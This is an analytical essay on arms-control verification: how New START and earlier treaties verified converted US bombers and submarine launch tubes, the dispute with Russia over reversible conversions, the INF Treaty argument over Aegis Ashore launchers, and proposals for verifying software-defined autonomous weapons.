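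Each converted bomber then went to a viewing site. After the owner gave notice that the work was complete, the other side had 30 days to inspect the bomber, which could not fly during that time. Grounding the bomber presumably made it harder to alter or swap before inspectors arrived. A submarine with converted tubes had to be available for inspection at its base for 30 days.

The treaty database listed the distinguishing features under headings for the aircraft's exterior, the underside of its wings and fuselage, and its weapons bays. The owner had to report any change to these features within five days. A type with only one variant needed no entry, so the database listed features for the B-52 but not for the B-2, since every B-2 was nuclear-capable. Every bomber also had a unique identifier, normally its existing serial number, so that inspectors could match an aircraft with its declared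 status.

### The B-1B: sealed joints, then a welded sleeve

The B-1B went through two stages. During the START I years it counted as a nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles. The aircraft had attachment joints for cruise missile pylons along its fuselage, so the United States had to show that it could not use them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004) lists the features that inspectors could look for:

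| Where | Declared feature |
|---|---|
| Top of the fuselage | No large vertical blade antenna near the middle of the wing |
| Under the fuselage | Five or seven attachment joints on each side, covered by "a process equivalent to welding" |
| Under the fuselage | One more joint on each side, left uncovered because ground crews use it to jack up the aircraft |
| Weapons bays | The bulkhead between the forward and intermediate bays still in its original place, and all bay doors 4.56 metres long |

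The antenna worked much like the markers under SALT II, since its absence did not obviously prevent the bomber from carrying anything. The bay was much better evidence, because the American nuclear cruise missile was more than six metres long and could not fit behind a 4.56-metre door. The Air Force would have had to move the bulkhead to make room, and an inspector could have detected that with a tape measure.

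The covers caused a dispute because the United States replaced them and the treaty did not define "a process equivalent to welding". In March 2004 the American delegation told START I's compliance commission that American mechanics had bonded the covers to the aircraft with metal epoxy, added rivets to the oblong covers and bolts to the circular ones, and painted over the result.

An inspector looking at a finished bomber would see only painted covers and would have to take the strength of the bond partly on trust. To settle the issue, the United States offered inspections of the B-1s at every base where it kept them, which would not count toward the treaty's quotas. It would brief the inspectors on how it had replaced the covers and account for any aircraft that were away. It also promised advance notice of future changes to the covers, unless flight safety made that impossible.

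The United States dropped the B-1's nuclear mission in 1994, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *B-1B Lancer*, but the aircraft still counted as a nuclear bomber for 13 more years. The treaty classified the aircraft by how it was equipped, and the Air Force did not start changing its equipment until November 2007.

Air Force mechanics then welded a metal sleeve into the rear attachment point of each set, which prevented anyone from fitting a cruise missile pylon. They also removed two cable connectors used only for nuclear weapons from each weapons bay, so that the signal that prepares a weapon for arming could not reach it. Master Sergeant Brian Hudson, an Air Force avionics manager, gave a slightly different account in *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes, But the Bomber Will Still Get New* (2017), saying that mechanics cut and removed bundles of wire in the bays and finally destroyed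 the pylons.

The work began under START I and ended in March 2011, a month after New START entered into force, so the Air Force was relying on an electrical change to make the bays non-nuclear even under the stricter treaty. The sleeve was a more tangible obstacle, because an inspector could see it and a mechanic would have to cut or grind it out. The attachment points could still be used for other purposes. Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026) describes a new pylon that uses six of the old cruise missile hard points.

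New START's limits stopped applying to the B-1B once no nuclear-equipped aircraft of that type remained. Because this left no nuclear version for comparison, the parties recorded the features of the converted aircraft instead. A separate agreed statement added further checks that let Russia confirm the B-1B still could not employ nuclear weapons.

### The B-52H: missing switches and missing fins

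The B-52H was harder to divide into two groups because the Air Force wanted to keep 46 of them nuclear-capable and use the rest for conventional missions. The Air Force finished converting the first B-52H to conventional-only use at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in the summer of 2015. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* reports that the plan was to convert 30 operational bombers and 12 in storage, and that the conversion preserved the aircraft's full conventional capabilities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Select B-52s Enter Denuclearization* adds that the Air Force converted the stored aircraft to avoid having to destroy them.

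The War Zone's *Making the Entire B-52 Fleet Nuclear Capable* quotes a Russian letter to the United States that contains the most detailed public list of the changes. The Air Force removed the nuclear code enabling switch and an interconnection box, and mounted a plate to stop anyone from reinstalling the switch. It also removed the relevant cable connectors and capped the wires. Russian inspectors attended the exhibition of the first converted bomber on 10 September 2015, where they could compare these declared changes with the equipment on that aircraft. Measuring the bomb bay would not have revealed the conversion, because the bay was no smaller than before.

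The external feature that marked a B-52H as nuclear-capable was a pair of small fins, which were removed from converted aircraft. *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024) describes them as horizontal triangles about 30 cm long, one on each side of the rear fuselage. The fins are reportedly dead antennas from an old jamming system, so removing them does not change what a B-52 can carry, and the evidence of a conversion is inside the aircraft.

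Outsiders can nevertheless use the fins to tell which bombers have been converted. In March 2023 a journalist reported that a nuclear-capable B-52 had taken part in an exercise over the Yellow Sea. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists saw no fins in video of the aircraft and identified it as a converted bomber. Scappatura and Tanter used dated photographs to classify all 76 bombers in the active fleet, and rated their confidence as high for 75 of them. Their method depends on what Air Force officials told Kristensen and others informally, because Kristensen knew of no public document that explains what the fins mean.

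The Air Force converted 41 bombers by March 2017, one fewer than planned because an aircraft was destroyed in an accident. Russia could not easily have checked each one. Inspections of converted weapons counted against an annual quota of eight, which also had to cover other sites, so Russia had about 12 inspections in total during the year and a half of conversion work. Inspectors could presumably look at several bombers on one visit, especially at the storage site in Arizona. Even so, Russia probably accepted many of the conversions based on the exhibition, the recorded features and the American notifications.

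Russia did not convert any of its heavy bombers in this way, so only the United States needed to convince the other side that a bomber still in service had lost its nuclear capability.

### The Ohio-class submarines: cruise missiles in ballistic missile tubes

The US Navy converted its four oldest Ohio-class submarines, the *Ohio*, *Michigan*, *Florida* and *Georgia*, between 2002 and 2008. Each had 24 tubes for Trident ballistic missiles. The Navy fitted 22 of the tubes to hold canisters with seven Tomahawk cruise missiles each, for a maximum of 154 per submarine. It turned the other two, nearest the bow, into chambers that let divers leave and enter the submarine.

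The conversion did not satisfy START I because the Navy had kept the missile section and its tubes, which were still wide enough for a Trident. As a result, 96 tubes stayed in the American count although none held a ballistic missile.

Under New START, an owner could now keep a tube and have it removed from the count if it could no longer launch a ballistic missile. A separate agreed statement covered the four submarines, which left the count after the United States exhibited them to Russian inspectors. An inspector looking into a converted tube would find a cruise missile canister or a diving chamber in place of a Trident. Since neither fits in the tube alongside a Trident, this is fairly strong evidence about the submarine on the day of the visit, but it is weaker evidence about the future because the wide tube is still there behind the canister.

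Inspectors did not watch the conversion because neither treaty allowed inspections at shipyards, where the parties thought they could not adequately protect sensitive equipment. Instead, the parties relied on satellites to follow submarines to the shipyard and on inspections at the submarine's base afterwards. Putting Tridents back would have meant removing the canisters and restoring the launch equipment, most likely in a shipyard. Satellites would probably have detected the submarine's arrival, but not the work inside its tubes.

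### Why the rules became looser

Russia had complained for years that START I was expensive and intrusive to carry out. In July 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev instructed their negotiators to simplify the verification system and reduce its cost. The United States also had its own reasons to want easier conversions, because it had four submarines and a fleet of B-1Bs that still counted as nuclear or had until recently. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) calls the resulting conversion and elimination rules "far less demanding" than START I's.

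| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminating a bomber | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two |
| Remains in view of satellites | 90 days, or until inspected | 60 days |
| Place of conversion | A declared conversion facility | Any declared facility, or where the item stands |
| Test for a conventional bomber | Bays and joints cannot carry nuclear weapons | Bomber cannot employ nuclear weapons |
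| Time to inspect a converted bomber | 20 days | 30 days |
| Eliminating submarine tubes | Remove the missile section, or the tubes and the hull around them | Remove the hatches, their fairings and any gas generators used to eject the missiles |

When New START entered into force, 39 retired B-52Gs still counted as deployed heavy bombers, although the Air Force no longer flew them. It planned to cut the tail off each one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The treaty required no further cuts, which saved work. Leaving the wings attached does not make a tailless aircraft more likely to fly again, so requiring fewer cuts gave up very little certainty.

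The change for submarines was a much larger concession. Under START I, removing the hatches and fairings took the tubes out of the count, but the owner then had to cut out the tubes. New START allowed the owner to stop at about the first step and leave the tubes in the hull. The owner could also convert some of a submarine's tubes and keep ballistic missiles in the others. The United States later did this on its 14 remaining ballistic missile submarines, disabling four tubes on each. Satellite images were unlikely to show whether a tube under a closed hatch was working or disabled, so the other side depended on inspections and on the recorded features.

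START I never required an owner to cut up a bomber it wanted to keep, and New START gave inspectors ten more days to inspect a converted one. But conversions became less certain under New START because the owner could devise the method and begin using it before the other side had accepted it. If inspectors attended the exhibition and were still not convinced, as Russia later said of the B-52H, their government could only take the matter to the commission, where neither side could overrule the other.

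## The dispute over conversions that can be undone

New START's limits took effect on 5 February 2018. Russia announced that month that it had met them but could not confirm that the United States had. The United States had converted 56 Trident launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers so that they would no longer count toward the limits. Russia said it could not establish that the tubes were unable to launch missiles or that the bombers were unable to use nuclear weapons. The United States had relied on these 97 conversions to meet the limits, which allowed each side at most 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

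According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a website run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, Russia had made this complaint before, and in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their differences but never issued it. In April 2018 Vladimir Ermakov, a senior official in the Russian foreign ministry, said that Moscow would discuss extending the treaty only once the United States fully complied with it. Russia later dropped that condition, and the two presidents extended the treaty in 2021.

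Russia also objected that the United States had stopped declaring four silos used for training, which was a much easier question. The treaty counted only "full-scale" training launchers, and the Americans said these replicas could not launch anything. Podvig largely agreed and thought a visit would settle the matter, since one of the bases had already offered the public a tour of its silo.

### A closure over the tube

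The Navy converted 56 tubes, four on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. According to Podvig, it removed the gas generators, which eject the missile from the tube, and bolted the covers shut. *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020) describes a steel closure fixed to the top of each converted tube. The tubes were as wide and deep as before, so a Trident would still fit.

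Russia argued that the Navy could easily remove the closure, and that the closure prevented inspectors from checking whether the tube could hold or launch a missile. The United States had removed components to disable the tubes, but would not let Russian inspectors verify the removal. Inspectors could therefore confirm that the closure was in place, but had to trust the American account of what was inside the tube.

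On the bombers, the Air Force had disabled the nuclear arming equipment but kept the attachment points, because conventional weapons use them too.

### What the treaty required

The United States held that New START never required a conversion to be irreversible, and that the other side's inspectors could find out if the owner later restored a weapon.

Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point. If a tube can still take a missile, he argued, it is an empty launcher, and empty launchers count. He suggested that the United States pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. On 18 April he revised this view after someone pointed him to the part of the protocol that lists ways to convert a submarine tube. An owner may use any one of them, such as making the tube too short or too narrow for a missile, or removing the gas generator. Podvig now thought Russia's point was perhaps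 "not as strong as I thought", though he still saw some merit in it.

The list supports the American view on irreversibility. Negotiators knew from START I how to require a lasting change, and this time they chose not to, partly because Russia itself had complained about the cost.

Russia's better argument rested on the requirement that the other party be able to "confirm the results" of a conversion. If this means that the other party must agree, each side has a veto, which the official US analysis of the treaty rules out. But it could also mean that inspectors must be able to see enough to judge for themselves. On that reading, the American case on the tubes is weak, because a party that chooses a permitted method must still show that it has carried out the conversion. Vaddi and Acton accept that the United States acted in good faith, but think Washington would probably have raised the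 same objections if the roles had been reversed.

Russia's case was weaker for the bombers, because inspectors could at least look at the capped wires and empty switch mounting, and because any conversion that leaves a bomber able to drop conventional bombs will be partly reversible. Russia proposed that the United States keep the converted aircraft at bases with no nuclear infrastructure. The treaty did not require this, and the United States refused. Vaddi and Acton read the proposal as a tacit admission that no technical change would have satisfied Moscow.

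### The odds of catching a restored bomber

The American argument depends on how likely inspectors were to notice a reversal. Suppose the Air Force secretly restored 5 of the 41 converted bombers, and Russian inspectors examined 8 of the 41 at random. The probability that the first bomber they choose is still conventional is 36/41. If it is, the probability for the second is 35/40, and so on down to 29/34 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives about a 32% chance that inspectors miss all five restored bombers, and so about a 68% chance that they catch at least one.

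The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of restored bombers. The last column gives the results if inspectors recognise a restored bomber only half the time.

| Bombers secretly restored | Chance of catching at least one | Chance if inspectors recognise only half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 10 | 92% | 66% |

A 68% risk of exposure would probably deter a government that wanted to keep the treaty. If the five bombers stayed restored and inspectors drew another eight the next year, the risk would rise to about 90%. Inspectors are most likely to miss the smallest violations, which matter least, but five B-52s can together carry 100 cruise missiles, equal to about 6% of the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

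The example favors the inspectors in one respect, because Russia had to spread its annual quota of eight inspections across other weapons and sites too. If it had used two inspections on the B-52s and examined one aircraft each time, its chance of finding at least one of the five would have been 23%. Examining several aircraft per visit would have raised that chance.

Random checks can also detect a reversal only if it lasts until an inspection. If an owner waits for a crisis and restores its bombers between two inspections, earlier visits will have correctly found the bombers still converted. The other side's warning time then depends on how long the restoration takes.

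The odds of detecting a restored launcher were worse for the submarines. New START let Russia inspect only one converted tube on each submarine visit. If the Navy had restored one of a submarine's four converted tubes, inspectors visiting that submarine would have had a one-in-four chance of choosing it, and they would still have seen a steel closure. The Navy could in principle have put a gas generator back and refitted the closure, then unbolted it later. More visits would hardly have helped if inspectors could not recognise a restored tube.

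As a remedy, Vaddi and Acton proposed that a follow-on treaty require the owner to make each converted tube too short or too narrow for a ballistic missile, as the United States had done on its four cruise missile submarines. Inspectors could check every converted tube on a submarine by looking into it from above. The U.S. Navy would have to convert its 56 tubes again to keep them out of the count. Russia would have found it awkward to object, because it had already accepted this method for the cruise missile submarines.

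This would have addressed the visibility problem well but done less to prevent reversal. A shipyard can remove whatever narrows the tube, though that presumably takes longer than unbolting a closure.

### When the inspections stopped

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. Russia cited American actions over the war in Ukraine, but *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) points out that Russia had by then been unhappy with the bomber conversions for almost five years.

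In the sampling example, the number of bombers examined falls from eight to zero, so inspectors have no chance of catching a reversal. Satellite images could still show the fins on nuclear-capable B-52s, but a government restoring aircraft in secret would leave the fins off.

The American assurance that inspectors would notice a change therefore held for only about two years after Russia's 2018 statement. A tube full of concrete would have stayed unusable even without inspections, which is a good practical argument for conversions that are hard to undo, even if the treaty did not require them. Russia was in a poor position to make that argument after 2023, because its own suspension was blocking the inspections.

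### What it costs to go back

The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 converted B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, said, "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy".

Knight expected the Air Force to do the work during maintenance it had already planned and to finish by 2029. Its bomber chief, Brigadier General Erik Quigley, said this would take some planning because the Air Force usually sets the maintenance schedule two years ahead. The 2029 date is therefore probably based more on that schedule than on the hours of work each aircraft needs. The Air Force converted 41 bombers in about a year and a half, and it might restore them just as quickly if it made the job a priority.

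Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, disagreed about the expense. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes him as saying that restoration would cost "a great deal of money". He also worried that it would interrupt the upgrades meant to keep the B-52 flying into the 2050s. Delays to new engines and radars could well cost more than the switches and cables, so his objection and the Air Force's low estimate may both be right. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot now at a think tank, thought that the wiring was probably still in place and that mechanics could put the missing parts back. He described the conversions as a hedge against future uncertainty, though Russia had objected to them because they could be undone.

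Congress authorised the reversal before the treaty ended. Section 1626 of the annual defence act, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, lets the Secretary of the Air Force reconvert the bombers once New START is no longer in force. If the Air Force uses this power, it must begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. Scappatura and Tanter note that the law does not specify whether it covers the ten converted bombers in storage as well as the 30 in the active fleet.

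Reopening the submarine tubes looks more expensive. In June 2025 a draft budget bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) set aside $62 million to convert Ohio-class tubes "to accept additional missiles". If this was meant to cover all 56 tubes, each would cost about $1.1 million, seven times the estimate for a bomber. The draft barred the Navy from committing the money before 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire. Inside Government Contracts' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Makes $150B Investment in Defense* (2025) lists Ohio-class submarines among the nuclear programmes that received money in the final law.

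### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections, so neither side could have used them to check the converted weapons. President Trump said in October that the offer sounded like a good idea, but in January he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a new, modernised treaty instead of an extension, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) he declined to take up Putin's proposal.

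TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* describes a report that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were discussing an informal commitment to keep the limits for at least six months. When asked whether the two sides had reached a temporary agreement, the White House press secretary answered "Not to my knowledge." In April, Gebara (2026) testified to Congress for the Air Force that no formal limits now constrained the two countries.

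Air Force Global Strike Command said soon after the expiry that it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President", but would not comment on its plans. TWZ reported that, at that point, the government had not laid out any specific plan to change its nuclear forces, and 30 of the 76 B-52s were still limited to conventional weapons.

The Navy's sealed tubes also seem to have stayed out of use, at least at first. Defense One (2026) reports that in March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators the fleet had 14 Ohio-class submarines with 20 usable tubes each, or 280 in all. Reopening the other four on each submarine would raise the total to 336. Correll was more concerned about the next class, whose 12 planned submarines would have only 192 tubes in all, and he argued for more capacity at sea. That spring, Arms Control Today's *Pentagon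 Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reported on a review of the size of the strategic forces.

If the United States restores these bombers and launch tubes, it will probably add fewer deliverable warheads than they could carry. At 20 cruise missiles each, the 46 nuclear-capable B-52s could carry 920, and a fleet of 76 could carry 1,520. But Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate of about 500 such missiles assigned to the B-52s, too few to fill even the existing 46. Until the Air Force has more missiles, restoring 30 bombers would mainly let it spread the same missiles over more aircraft.

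The tubes could add more. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* assumes that 12 of the 14 submarines are operational at a time, with up to 240 missiles and around 1,000 warheads, a little over four per missile. Four extra tubes on each of those submarines would hold 48 missiles, or about 200 warheads at the same loading. The United States could also add warheads to missiles it already deploys, without reversing any conversions. Podvig similarly said in 2018 that the disputed tubes did not matter much militarily but complicated extending the treaty.

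### START II's rule for bombers that might return

START II, the 1993 treaty that never took effect, explicitly allowed some bombers to switch from a nuclear to a conventional role and back. Each side could move up to 100 heavy bombers to a conventional role without modifying their weapons equipment. According to the U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), these bombers would not have counted toward START II's warhead limits, though each would still have counted as a nuclear bomber under START I. Only bombers that had never counted as carriers of long-range nuclear cruise missiles were eligible.

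Because the aircraft stayed physically able to carry nuclear weapons, the treaty restricted what the owner did with them:

- The owner had to base them separately from nuclear bombers, and at least 100 km from any store of nuclear weapons for heavy bombers.
- It could not use them in nuclear missions or exercises, and their crews could not train for such missions.
- If only part of a type changed role, the conventional aircraft needed a difference that satellites could observe and inspectors could see.

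The visible difference mainly helped the other side check that the conventional bombers were at their own bases. It did not have to be functional. An ordinary marker is adequate because the evidence about a bomber's role comes from where it is and what its crew practises.

After giving 90 days' notice, the owner could return a bomber to the nuclear role. The bomber then counted as carrying all the nuclear weapons it was equipped for, and it could never become conventional under this rule again. If only some of the conventional bombers returned, they needed another observable difference. A satellite analyst might therefore have had to tell apart three groups of the same type of aircraft.

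The United States wanted the option because it planned to give the B-1 a conventional role but might need it as a nuclear bomber when the B-52H retired. Instead, the Air Force removed the B-1's nuclear equipment and still flies the B-52.

START II was much stricter about silos for the SS-18, Russia's largest missile, which counted as carrying ten warheads. Russia could keep 90 of these silos for a smaller missile, but only after pouring concrete five metres deep in each and fitting a ring too narrow for an SS-18 to pass through. The official analysis said these changes would be "extremely difficult and time-consuming to reverse". The treaty does not explain the difference, but the size of the threat was probably one reason. Another may be that silos cannot be moved to a separate base, so satellites would have had little to watch if Russia had left them unmodified.

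Russia's later proposal to keep converted B-52s away from nuclear bases was close to a condition the United States had accepted in START II, although START II's rule would not have covered the B-52H, a cruise missile carrier. Vaddi and Acton suggested a similar arrangement for new bombers such as the American B-21. A conventional version would stay out of the count only if the owner based it apart from the nuclear ones. The owner could later move it to a nuclear base, where it would count, but could not move a nuclear bomber the other way.

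A government that meant to cheat would not give 90 days' notice, but it would still have to bring its bombers together with nuclear weapons stored at least 100 km from their bases. Satellites would have some chance of seeing that movement, but much less chance of seeing a mechanic refit a switch inside a B-52.

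## Weapons whose capability depends on software

The US Air Force converted B-52s to conventional-only use by removing switches and cables, and an inspector could check that these parts were gone. Another dispute between Washington and Moscow, under the 1987 INF Treaty, was partly about software, which nobody can see by looking at a weapon. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

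### The launchers in Romania and Poland

The Mk 41 is a set of vertical launch tubes on US Navy ships. It can fire missile defence interceptors, such as the SM-3, and also the Tomahawk, an intermediate-range cruise missile. This was lawful at sea because the treaty covered only ground-launched missiles. Arms Control Today reported in 2014 that the question arose because the United States planned to put the launcher on land as part of Aegis Ashore, a missile defence system. It chose sites at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland, each with a radar, a command centre and a launcher for 24 interceptors.

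Russia objected that the tubes could also hold Tomahawks. In April 2017 its foreign ministry called the deployment a "flagrant violation" of the treaty, according to the Azerbaijani news agency APA.

The United States answered that a launch tube is only part of a weapon. In the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*, the defence official McKeon conceded that Aegis Ashore "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", but said it lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a land-attack missile and had never been tested with a Tomahawk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* quotes a December 2017 State Department statement that repeats these points.

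The INF Treaty had a type rule for launchers, much like SALT II's. Once a launcher had fired a particular banned cruise missile, "all launchers of that type" counted as launchers for that missile, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* explains. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that Russia's legal claim failed because no Mk 41 had fired a Tomahawk from land while the treaty was in force. The rule relied on launches because other countries can observe them. It did not address Russia's actual worry, that a launcher might be able to fire a banned missile even if it had never done so.

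The United States, for its part, accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Both countries suspended the treaty in February 2019. That month, according to RFE/RL, Russia again objected to the Mk 41, and the Romanian minister Teodor Melescanu called this an excuse for Russia's own violations. The treaty lapsed on 2 August.

### The test of August 2019

On 18 August, 16 days later, the US Defense Department fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 on San Nicolas Island, California. The department announced that the missile left a "ground mobile launcher" and hit its target after more than 500 km (DSIAC, *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test*, 2019). The Federation of American Scientists thought the launcher looked bolted to a semi-trailer. It saw no sign of a secret programme, since the missile and launcher already existed and officials had announced the test in March.

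President Putin drew the opposite conclusion from the speed of the test, saying the Americans must have started work before announcing their withdrawal. He also said the sites in Romania and Poland could launch the same missile. "All you have to do is change the software," he told reporters in Helsinki on 21 August, according to RFE/RL's *Putin Slams U.S. Missile Test, Downplays Moscow Protests*. Interfax's *U.S. missile test gives irrefutable evidence Americans violated INF Treaty* reports that two days later he told his security council the American violation was now obvious.

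The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile* describes the launcher as the same as the one in Romania, though "in a different configuration". It also notes that the US government had repeatedly denied that Aegis Ashore could launch cruise missiles.

The test proved that a Mk 41 on land can fire a Tomahawk with the right supporting equipment. The American statements were that the European sites lacked this equipment, so the test did not contradict them or show that the launchers in Romania had broken the treaty. But if the treaty had still been in force, the test would have helped Russia's case a great deal, because the two governments would have had to argue about whether the Romanian launchers were of the same type as the one tested.

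The more important disagreement was over how much work a conversion would take. If Putin was right, technicians could make the change indoors and Russia would get no warning. If the American list was accurate, they would also need fire-control hardware and support equipment, which an inspector could have looked for. But the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. "How would we know what they will deploy in Romania and Poland," Putin asked, according to DW's *Putin vows 'symmetric response' to US missile test* (2019). The Federation of American Scientists agreed that Russia had only an American promise to rely on, but doubted that any amount of openness would have satisfied Putin, who seemed to object mainly to having missile defences in Europe at all.

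INF inspectors had earlier distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which was banned, and the SS-25, which was not. They did so by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles had different warhead arrangements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has nothing equivalent yet.

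### Piloted and autonomous weapons

A remotely piloted drone sends video to a person, who picks a target and transmits an order to fire. The drone's computer then releases the weapon. In an autonomous version, a program on board analyses the video and gives the order instead. Both versions need a camera, a flight computer and a weapon, and the autonomous one may well keep its radio so that someone can supervise it. One aircraft could even have a setting to switch between the two modes.

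Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a vehicle's sensors may be visible while the algorithm that uses them is not. Watching an attack would not help much, since a drone flies and fires the same way whether a person or software gave the order. A drone with no radio receiver would be an exception, because nobody could be piloting it remotely, but having a receiver does not show that a person is in control.

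### Limits on size, payload and behaviour

A treaty could ignore the software and limit characteristics that outsiders can see and owners cannot easily change. Lamberth and Scharre list size, weight, power, endurance and payload. If governments feared swarms of small autonomous drones that attack people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those with remote human pilots. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missiles instead of only the nuclear-armed ones.

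Banning the hardware, whatever software it runs, makes violations much easier to recognise. Lamberth and Scharre find that armies in wartime have generally kept to complete bans better than to rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which gives some support for a simple rule. But such a ban also covers weapons nobody objected to. Lamberth and Scharre also observe that arms control succeeds most often for weapons without great military value, and armed forces that rely on cheap piloted drones would be reluctant to give them up because different software could turn them into prohibited weapons.

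The example also has a practical weakness. Although a drone's size is hard to change, a soldier can arm a commercial drone by attaching a small explosive, so a country could comply by storing its drones and explosives separately. Limits on traits should work better for large systems, such as uncrewed bombers or warships, where payload depends on the vehicle's structure.

Governments could instead regulate how a system behaves. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous naval vessels behave near other ships, including how an armed vessel should signal that it is about to use force. Other crews could see whether a vessel followed the rules without inspecting its software. This cannot work for uses that outsiders never see, such as AI in nuclear command and control. Past compliance is also a poor guide to future behaviour, because the owner can update the software.

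### Inspecting only what AI must not control

A hidden program anywhere in a drone might control the weapon, but no military is likely to let inspectors examine all of a drone's software. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021) proposes a narrower inspection. A drone's computer system has subsystems for navigation, communications, targeting, weapon release and other functions. The owner would declare some of these "verification zones" and open their code or hardware to inspectors. Inspectors could not examine the rest, called "quarantine zones", and would have to assume they contained AI.

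If the rule is that a human must decide to use force, the weapon release subsystem has to be a verification zone. Inspectors check that it contains no AI, then trace every input that can reach it. They can certify the drone if orders to fire can come only from a transparent zone under human control, but not if an order could come from a quarantine zone.

The owner could physically separate the zones by leaving out any connection between them, or route all commands through a "verification checkpoint", a short program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send coordinates to the weapon but not the order to fire. Inspectors would be far more likely to understand this one program than the drone's whole code.

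The idea resembles the arrangement for centrifuge plants, where inspectors check the pipes without seeing inside the centrifuges. For a drone, inspectors would check the internal connections that determine which subsystems can fire its weapon, without seeing its guidance algorithms.

On a remotely piloted drone, the order to fire arrives by radio. Even if inspectors established that only the radio receiver can trigger the weapon, they would not know whether a pilot or a program at the ground station sent the signal. They would have to inspect the ground station too, and probably any network connected to it. The target coordinates may also come from software. If AI selects the target and a person merely presses a button, the drone passes the inspection even though the person may have decided very little.

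Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, that a checkpoint could slow a system down, and that openness makes hacking easier. Governments would probably have to introduce the zones gradually, as they design new weapons. If they refused to open any code, inspectors could look for specialised AI chips instead, but Mittelsteadt calls this a blunt method, suitable for a first pass. Ordinary processors can also run AI, especially the modest amount a small drone needs.

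All these inspections also go out of date quickly, because the owner can install new software as soon as the inspectors leave. An inspector could record a short digital fingerprint of the approved code and check the installed code against it at the next visit. Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the electromagnetic radiation that a computer gives off as it runs, which might reveal unexpected activity. This would be the kind of physical measurement that Fujimoto and Benz find missing, but it needs much more research.

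Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would alert inspectors to any change in a weapon's software. But if a military installed a harmless improvement just before a conflict, the alert might convince its opponent that the military was breaking the agreement. Another option is to store the approved code in read-only memory, so that changing it means replacing a part. This is closer to a welded sleeve on a bomber, though it would also stop the owner from quickly fixing a dangerous fault.

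### Records of who gave the order

Tracing a drone's connections shows who could order an attack, but investigators need a record to find out who ordered a particular one. A checkpoint would be a sensible place to keep that record because every firing command passes through it. The drone could log the time, the target and the operator's digital signature, and an outside body could examine the log after a disputed strike.

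A log of signed attack approvals would help a government hold its own officers responsible, but it would be much weaker evidence between adversaries. The state under inspection would issue the signing keys and could let a program sign with one. Even a genuine signature shows only that someone approved the attack, not whether they had time to think about it. A drone that destroys itself on impact also destroys its log, unless it has already transmitted a copy.

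The records would also be sensitive. A complete set would show where a military uses its drones and how fast its crews work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the same problem in monitoring AI computing, where a series of innocuous compliance reports may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. An adversary could also store the reports and analyse them later with better tools.

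### What Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts

Vaynman and Volpe offer a general explanation of why states accept intrusive checks on some technologies and reject them for others. One of the two properties it rests on is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. This depends on physical features, on whether the military and civilian versions are developed and deployed differently, and on how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect cheating.

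Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who come to check one thing are likely to learn secrets about many others. The combinations lead to different predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range ballistic missiles since the 1970s | States protect their secrets by using satellites or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
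| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections: production of nuclear material | "Dead zone", where agreements usually fail: satellites since the 1970s, drones, cyber weapons |

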